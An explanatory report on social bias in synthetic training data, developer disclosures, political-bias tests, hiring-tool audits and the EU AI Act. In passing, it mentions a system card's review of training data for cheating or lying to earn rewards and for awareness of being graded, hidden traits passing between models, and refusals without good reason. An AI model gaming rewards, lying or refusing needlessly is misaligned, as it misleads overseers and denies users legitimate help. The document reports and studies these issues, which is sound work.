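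The evidence for these improvements is fairly weak, because the study made many comparisons and the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the method did nothing. With GPT-4o-mini, which had started to favour women, Li and colleagues tried only the warning and masking. Masking increased the share of men hired, but a gap remained.

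Larger models don't seem to solve the problem either. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the salary gap after training on synthetic text generally grew with model size.

### Selecting among generated answers

In their study of models that repeatedly learn from their own output, Wang, Cai and colleagues tried to reduce bias by choosing which answers to train on. For each prompt, the model wrote at least four candidates, and each candidate received the score

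R = 1 × (fluency) + 3 × (similarity).

Fluency runs from 0 to 1. In the test with news articles, similarity is +1 if the candidate is close enough to the human author's continuation of the article, and −1 otherwise. A similar candidate with a fluency of 0.2 therefore scores 3.2, while a dissimilar one with a fluency of 1 scores −2. Fluency affects the ranking only among candidates with the same similarity score. The method also generates more candidates for prompts from the disadvantaged side and keeps more of them.

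This approach reduced political bias more than four alternatives did, including one that kept all the data from earlier rounds. Keeping the old data worked better in a second test, on the model's preference for factual over creative answers.

In the news test, the method used the human continuation of each article to score the candidates, an advantage that a company may not have. A company that trains on answers to new questions has no human answers to compare them with, and if it had them, it could train on them directly. Wang, Cai and colleagues also warn that badly designed scoring rules can introduce bias.

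The remedies differ in the information they need and in how widely researchers have tested them:

| Remedy | Information about groups | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Personas from official statistics | Population figures | Several, including Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek model |
| Fixing group and label first | A group for each prompt | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B, also GPT-4o-mini |
| Warning before synthetic text | None | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B, also GPT-4o-mini |
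| Masking | A list of names and group words | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B, also GPT-4o-mini |
| Penalty on differences from real text | None | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Selection by score | A group for each prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

All the models in the last five rows are small by current standards.

### Generating more members of a small group

Suppose the researcher with the heart-attack detector has records of 9,500 men and 500 women and can't get any more. She could train a generator on the women's records and produce another 9,000. Women would then make up half the data, and training would give errors on them as much weight as errors on men.

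But the 9,000 new records contain no new observations of women. If 100 of the 500 women had heart attacks, and 30 of those had no chest pain, the estimate that 30 per cent of women's heart attacks occur without chest pain has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A generator trained only on these records will reproduce roughly the same percentage across thousands of synthetic patients, making the estimate look far more precise without making it more accurate.

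The researcher could also balance the groups by reweighting the real data so that each woman counts 19 times. A trial that compares generated records only with the original, unbalanced data therefore can't show whether any improvement came from generation or just from balancing. It should also include the reweighted real data.

*Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) gives two reasons why generation might still do better than reweighting. Data that look complicated may vary in only a few basic ways, and a generator that learns these can produce realistic examples that lie between the real ones. Slightly imperfect new examples can also stop a model from memorising the few real ones. The paper cites studies in several fields, including one with scarce pandemic data, in which generated data improved predictions, and others that found gains for small subgroups. But it advises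 some scepticism, because generators usually need a lot of data themselves.

### Where the missing information comes from

A generator trained on few members of a group can model them better only with information from outside the dataset. Sometimes people supply this information as a rule. For example, a rotated X-ray still shows the same disease, so a developer can safely add rotated copies. The information can also come from a second dataset, perhaps from a hospital that treats more women. Van Breugel and van der Schaar describe generators that combine a large dataset with a small one from the population of interest. Combining datasets works well for images but is much harder for tables, and one method for medical tables needs a lot of data from the target population too.

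A generator can also borrow patterns from the majority group's data. This is reasonable for features the groups share, such as scanner noise in images, but fails for features that differ between them. A generator that fills gaps in women's records with men's symptoms would teach the detector to look for men's heart attack symptoms in women. Large models trained on the web draw on data about many more people, but they also inherit the web's gaps and stereotypes.

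The best test would use real women from a hospital that supplied no training data. If the women came from a hospital that had supplied training data, the detector might do well only because it had learned the habits of that hospital's doctors.

A large synthetic dataset can be based on little real data. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics contains 100,000 invented people derived from scans of 511 real ones, according to *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024). Only 30 of the scans show Black men, and even fewer show Black women. Software can change the hair, expression and clothes, but Whitney and Norman doubt that it can reproduce how faces vary within a group from so few examples.

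Whitney and Norman had a similar problem with a commercial tool, Synthesis AI, while preparing a test of face recognition. They asked for people of random race and got equal numbers of women and men, but most of the faces were white. The software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. They don't report how accurate a model trained on either set of faces would be, so these cases show gaps in the data but not how those gaps affect recognition.

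### Representative training batches

Wyllie and colleagues tried to counter the drift in their chains of image models by changing which examples each model learned from. For each small batch of training examples, their method, STAR, generates a somewhat larger pool and selects equal numbers from every combination of group and label where possible. If a combination has too few examples, STAR fills the remaining places at random.

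In this invented example, the batch has 100 places, so each of the four combinations should get 25. The pool is 25 per cent larger than the batch, as in most of the experiments.

| | In the pool | Chosen for the quota | Added at random (average) | Final batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive | 70 | 25 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| Men, negative | 30 | 25 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Women, positive | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
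| Women, negative | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

STAR uses every woman in the pool, but this raises women's share only from 20 to 25 per cent. A larger pool would help but require more computation. STAR also requires a group label for each person, which Wyllie and colleagues predicted with a separate classifier.

STAR reduced the gaps between groups in selection rates and equalized odds when each classifier learned from the previous one's labels. It did so on two datasets of coloured digits and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The digits are better evidence, because the CelebA classifiers were close to random guessing from the start, and a small gap between groups means little in a barely accurate classifier.

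STAR did not improve fairness on FairFace, a dataset of faces from seven racial groups in fairly balanced numbers. Despite this balance, the generator produced too few faces from the groups other than white, so STAR had too few to choose from.

Wyllie and colleagues measured all these results on real images held back from the same collections, so the tests don't show how well the classifiers would work on photographs from other sources. When half of the training data was real, fairness was already much better and STAR improved it far less.

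### Data that look fair

Some generators are designed to remove an unfair pattern from the data instead of adding records of more people. A developer chooses a fairness criterion, and the generator produces records that satisfy it. Van Breugel and van der Schaar warn that a model trained on these records may still be unfair, and an example with the imaginary lender shows why.

Suppose 80 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants live in district 1, and the two groups are the same size. In district 1, 90 per cent of people repay their loans, compared with 30 per cent in district 2. A data publisher copies the real records but assigns everyone's race at random. In the new data, race is unrelated to everything else, so a model that approves everyone from district 1 accepts 60 per cent of each group. On real applicants, the same model accepts 80 per cent of white applicants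 and 40 per cent of Black applicants.

Van Breugel and van der Schaar reply that a better generator can avoid this. They point to DECAF, which van Breugel and others built around a causal model of the data. It guarantees that the best possible predictor trained on its output is fair by the chosen criterion. In the lender's case, such a generator could remove the link between district and repayment, so the district would not help a model predict repayment in the synthetic data.

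The guarantee depends on knowing how people will use the final model, which a publisher often doesn't know. The correction can also reduce accuracy. If district were the lender's only information, the original rule would be correct for 82 per cent of applicants. Without district, the most accurate rule would be to approve everyone, which is correct for 66 per cent. Van Breugel and van der Schaar therefore suggest that a developer may prefer to limit the gap, for example with the four-fifths ratio, instead of removing it.

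### Diversity without participation

Whitney and Norman call the use of synthetic data "diversity-washing" when it seems to address criticism of a dataset but leaves the underlying problem unsolved. For example, a company accused of having too few images of Black women in its data can quickly generate thousands more. If it then announces that its data are balanced, police forces and judges may trust a face recognition system that still misidentifies real Black women.

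Testing the system on real people can answer part of this objection. If its error rates are low for Black women whose images were not in its training data, the improvement is real. Without such a test, the number of synthetic faces is weak evidence of improvement.

Synthetic faces raise a problem of consent even if they make a system more accurate. When a company needs real photographs, the people in them can refuse or set conditions. With synthetic faces, the company can avoid asking, even if it made them from other people's pictures. Synthetic data can also make the law harder to enforce. The FTC has made companies such as Everalbum and Rite Aid delete models built with improperly collected data, but this requires knowing which data went into which model, and that can be hard to trace after several rounds of generation.

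Defenders of synthetic data can reply that collecting more real faces also has harms. Whitney and Norman acknowledge that gathering data about disadvantaged communities can expose them to more surveillance. They don't reject synthetic data altogether, and their argument is compatible with generating it from pictures that people agreed to share for that purpose.

Synthetic data can also protect privacy, but this protection may be weakest for the people whose data a developer most wants to add. Van Breugel and van der Schaar cite research in which attackers could tell with high precision whether a generator was trained on a particular person's record when that record was unusual. Unusual records are more likely to belong to members of minorities.

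## What developers and auditors report

Outsiders can rarely see the data used to train a commercial model, whether people or other models produced it, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes and on tests they can run on the finished system. Large developers describe each new model in a document called a system card or model card, which outlines the training data and reports the developer's own tests. Auditors test systems that other organisations built, sometimes because a law requires it.

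### What developers disclose about training data

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model. According to their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic trained the model on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Anthropic's description of the training data doesn't identify those other models, mention checking them for social bias, or give the share of synthetic data. The card also reviews training data, but the three parts of that review cover awareness of being graded, computer-use tasks, and cheating or lying to earn rewards.

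Anthropic also pays people to choose between answers and to test the model. It describes its standards for their pay and wellbeing but doesn't report their backgrounds, so outsiders can't tell whose preferences shaped the model.

Google is more specific about which models generate its synthetic data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro and the models based on it, states that Google generated synthetic data with the Gemini 3 family and may also use internal models. Teacher and student therefore belong to the same family. In the subliminal learning experiments, hidden traits passed mainly between closely matched models, so the shared family is a good reason to test for inherited bias, though it isn't evidence that any bias was inherited.

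Google describes filters for pornographic and violent material but no check on whether they removed more material about some groups than others. OpenAI found that problem in its DALL·E 2 filter only by checking for it. Google's summary also doesn't mention a bias check on the synthetic data.

Other Google documents add little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for all information about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which awards points for disclosure, gave Google no points on a question about its largest sources of user data. The newer summary mentions users' chats with Gemini as one source but doesn't give their share of the training data.

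Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish more detail. Arcee's report on Trinity Large gives the amount of synthetic text generated for the model, which Anthropic and Google don't give in these descriptions. Readers still can't tell from the amount whom the text describes or how it describes them.

### Bias tests in system cards

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 devotes about seven of its more than 200 pages to "bias and integrity", covering political even-handedness, the BBQ question set and election integrity. The table of contents lists no test of hiring decisions or dialect, where other researchers have found bias in models that do well on direct questions. A good BBQ score shows little about how a model behaves on other tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language and reports two multilingual tests.

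Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compared it with its predecessor, Opus 5. The new model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts and did slightly worse on election integrity, though that difference was within the margin of error. Such comparisons help a developer notice when a model has become worse, but they don't measure how the model will treat an employer's applicants.

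OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It was discussing tests of whether the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the same is true of tests for bias.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed their own tests for political bias, and both have a commercial reason to publish the results. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies face the Trump administration's new procurement rules and a political climate in which complaints of bias can become a serious business risk.

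In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that it weakens it. A language model then judges whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. Fortune reports these scores from November 2025:

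| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 (open-weight) | 66% |

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic's stricter reading seems right to me because it is fairer to the user, but it means Llama 4's low score depends partly on how a grader treats evasive answers.

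A model can be even-handed but inaccurate if its answers to the two sides are equally detailed and equally wrong. It can also be even-handed by refusing both requests, so Anthropic measured refusals separately and found that Claude's refusal rate was low.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes an OpenAI test that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic framed from five political perspectives. A language model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating charged language, expressing the tested model's own political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3. This relative figure doesn't show how much bias remains, since a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 and one from 0.50 to 0.35 are both reductions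 of 30 per cent.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations are not about politics. If 1 per cent of responses were political, 1 per cent of those could be biased and the overall figure would still be only 0.01 per cent. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI calls political bias in language models an open research problem.

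In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, did not find the number of pairs, the grader or a margin of error for these scores in the pages it consulted. The site ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. These results are consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99 per cent, because a model that is even-handed on only 92 per cent of pairs would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 36.

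### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent audit of automated hiring tools. Fortune (2026) calls it the first legislation aimed directly at algorithmic hiring. The auditor calculates the impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but the employer must publish a summary of the results, which applicants or regulators can judge for themselves.

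If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a difference among the top scorers. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 15 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women are in the top tenth. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top tenth will interview men at three times the rate of women.

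Few employers seem to publish audits. In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer had to publish one.

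Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the city's guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor pooled data from its employer clients, and that the official example appears to merge data from all of them. Their study shows that this pooling can hide bias.

### A hiring tool that passes overall and fails for particular jobs

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen job applicants by how they play online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the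 models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90 (52.5/58.3), which passes the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier study with pooled data.

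US guidelines apply the test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for every position with enough applicants who had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, with an overall rate of p, the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

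and its size must be at least 1.96. If a model recommends 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, z is 1.5 with 50 applicants in each group and 4.7 with 500. The ratio is 0.75 both times, but only the larger position would count. Testing jobs separately therefore has a cost, because a small employer may never have enough applicants to establish a gap.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces some false alarms. The table shows the share of positions with adverse impact after a correction for this:

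| Type of job | Against Black applicants | Against Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Legal | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Computing and mathematics | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Management | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Business and finance | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Sales | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| All positions tested | 10.6% | 5.3% |

The first two rows are based on only 8 to 12 positions each. For Hispanic and white applicants, the overall figures were 0.8 and 0.5 per cent. The positions with adverse impact were often large and received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

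Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out when the jobs are pooled. In the data, dilution by jobs with little or no adverse impact probably mattered more than cancellation, because very few positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Suppose a quarter of Black applicants apply for jobs with an impact ratio of 0.70, and the rest for jobs with a ratio of 0.97. If white applicants have the same selection rate everywhere, the pooled ratio is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

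The summary also claims that such tools increase racial bias. The study can't show this, because it has no data on how the same employers would have screened the same people without the tool. Adverse impact also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the needs of the job may justify a test. The data come from a single vendor that used games rather than résumés, and about 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race. Still, the gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, which is a reason not to rely on either precaution.

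### The same people rejected by many employers

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation, and neither did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. (The study uses a more exact baseline with each position's own rate, and the observed figures exceed that too.)

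This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections by several employers were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, and some may be rejected everywhere because they are poorly qualified for every job they choose. The study has no separate measure of ability, so it can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

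Applying to a wider range of jobs would reduce applicants' risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 of them. Each received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulation limited people to jobs connected to their earlier choices, they had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

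A standard bias audit doesn't measure the harm done when a tool rejects the same people at every company that uses it. This can happen even if the tool recommends the same share of every racial group.

### An audit repeated after a year

The pymetrics models always gave the same answer to the same data. Many employers now rent language models that the provider can change, but a New York audit counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit of such a model stays valid that long.

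Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university changed. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. This gave 216 versions of the founder, and each model judged every version 25 times. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

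Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. The table shows how strongly several characteristics affected its investments, measured as

d = (difference between the average amounts) / (standard deviation of the amounts).

| Founder's characteristic | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
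| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (compared with white American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The prompts were identical, character for character, so they can't explain the change. The study's nine effects, taken together, differed between the two Septembers by more than would be expected by chance (p = 0.005). The evidence for any single change is much weaker. None was significant when Facchini treated each of the 36 names as one observation and corrected for testing nine effects.

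Newer models from the same companies also favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's models changed most:

| Advantage of elite founders | DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investment | 7 points | 33 points |
| Average amount, funded founders only | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount, all founders | €31,421 | €75,055 |

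In the newer model, the preference had shifted to the decision about whom to fund, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts that funded founders received would have reported a large improvement. The choice of measure also mattered for Mistral, whose elite advantage fell from €24,084 to €19,691 while d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the amounts varied much less.

In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found a significant advantage for elite founders in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Women also had an advantage in almost every test, in line with the hiring experiments in which several models favoured them.

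Facchini concludes that the bias persists across a whole class of models, while an audit's evidence covers only one model and goes out of date. The experiment supports this conclusion for elite education, though Facchini doesn't claim that elite education is an unfair basis for investment. The conclusion is less convincing for social bias in general. For example, Gao and colleagues' hiring tests showed no racial bias common to the models that an audit of the whole class could have found.

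The study has other important limits:

- Facchini's software did not record which model answered in 2025, and the results can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced it.
- For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the effect of replacing the model can't be separated from other changes over time.
- Each model had only one repeat test after five weeks, which is too few to measure normal variation. In that time, the elite advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and Facchini can't tell whether this was a lasting change or noise.
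- Nobody checked how people or models perceive the 36 names, and each combination of gender and origin had only three.
- Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data from both Septembers.

The providers' documents give a stronger reason to repeat audits. Stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, and Mistral gave the same for one of its models, although both had stated periods of six months. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog. Developers' own tests can become outdated just as quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1.

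Facchini proposes that auditors test a provider's successive models as a class, that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that organisations repeat an audit whenever the model changes. The last two proposals would be useful even if the theory about classes were wrong. Testing a class can show which biases to look for, but the size of the elite advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, so an employer would still need results for the model it uses.

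### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the data used in AI systems. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, including tools that filter job applications. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The developer must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

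Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues also give. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as hiring tools, to December 2027 at the latest. Companies should check the current version of the Act before relying on the original date.

Article 10 makes no exception for synthetic data, so a developer who trains a high-risk hiring tool on invented applicants must check them for bias too. The article mentions synthetic data only as an alternative to sensitive personal data. A developer may use information such as people's race to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. This could make it harder to test the tool on real people whose group is known, which is the most important test, although a developer can argue that invented people are not an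 adequate substitute.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This requirement applies to a hiring tool that learns from its own past recommendations, but not to a general language model that a company trains on another model's output before release.

Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must publish a summary of their training content. Google's summary follows the official template, which has a section on synthetic data. Developers must also document any methods they use to detect bias in the data, but they only have to show this documentation to regulators on request. Google may therefore have checked its data for bias even though its summary doesn't mention a check.

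The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. Facchini notes that the Act doesn't appear to set a notice period for changes to a general-purpose model inside such a system. A company that sells a hiring tool could therefore be responsible for monitoring bias in a model that another company can change without warning.
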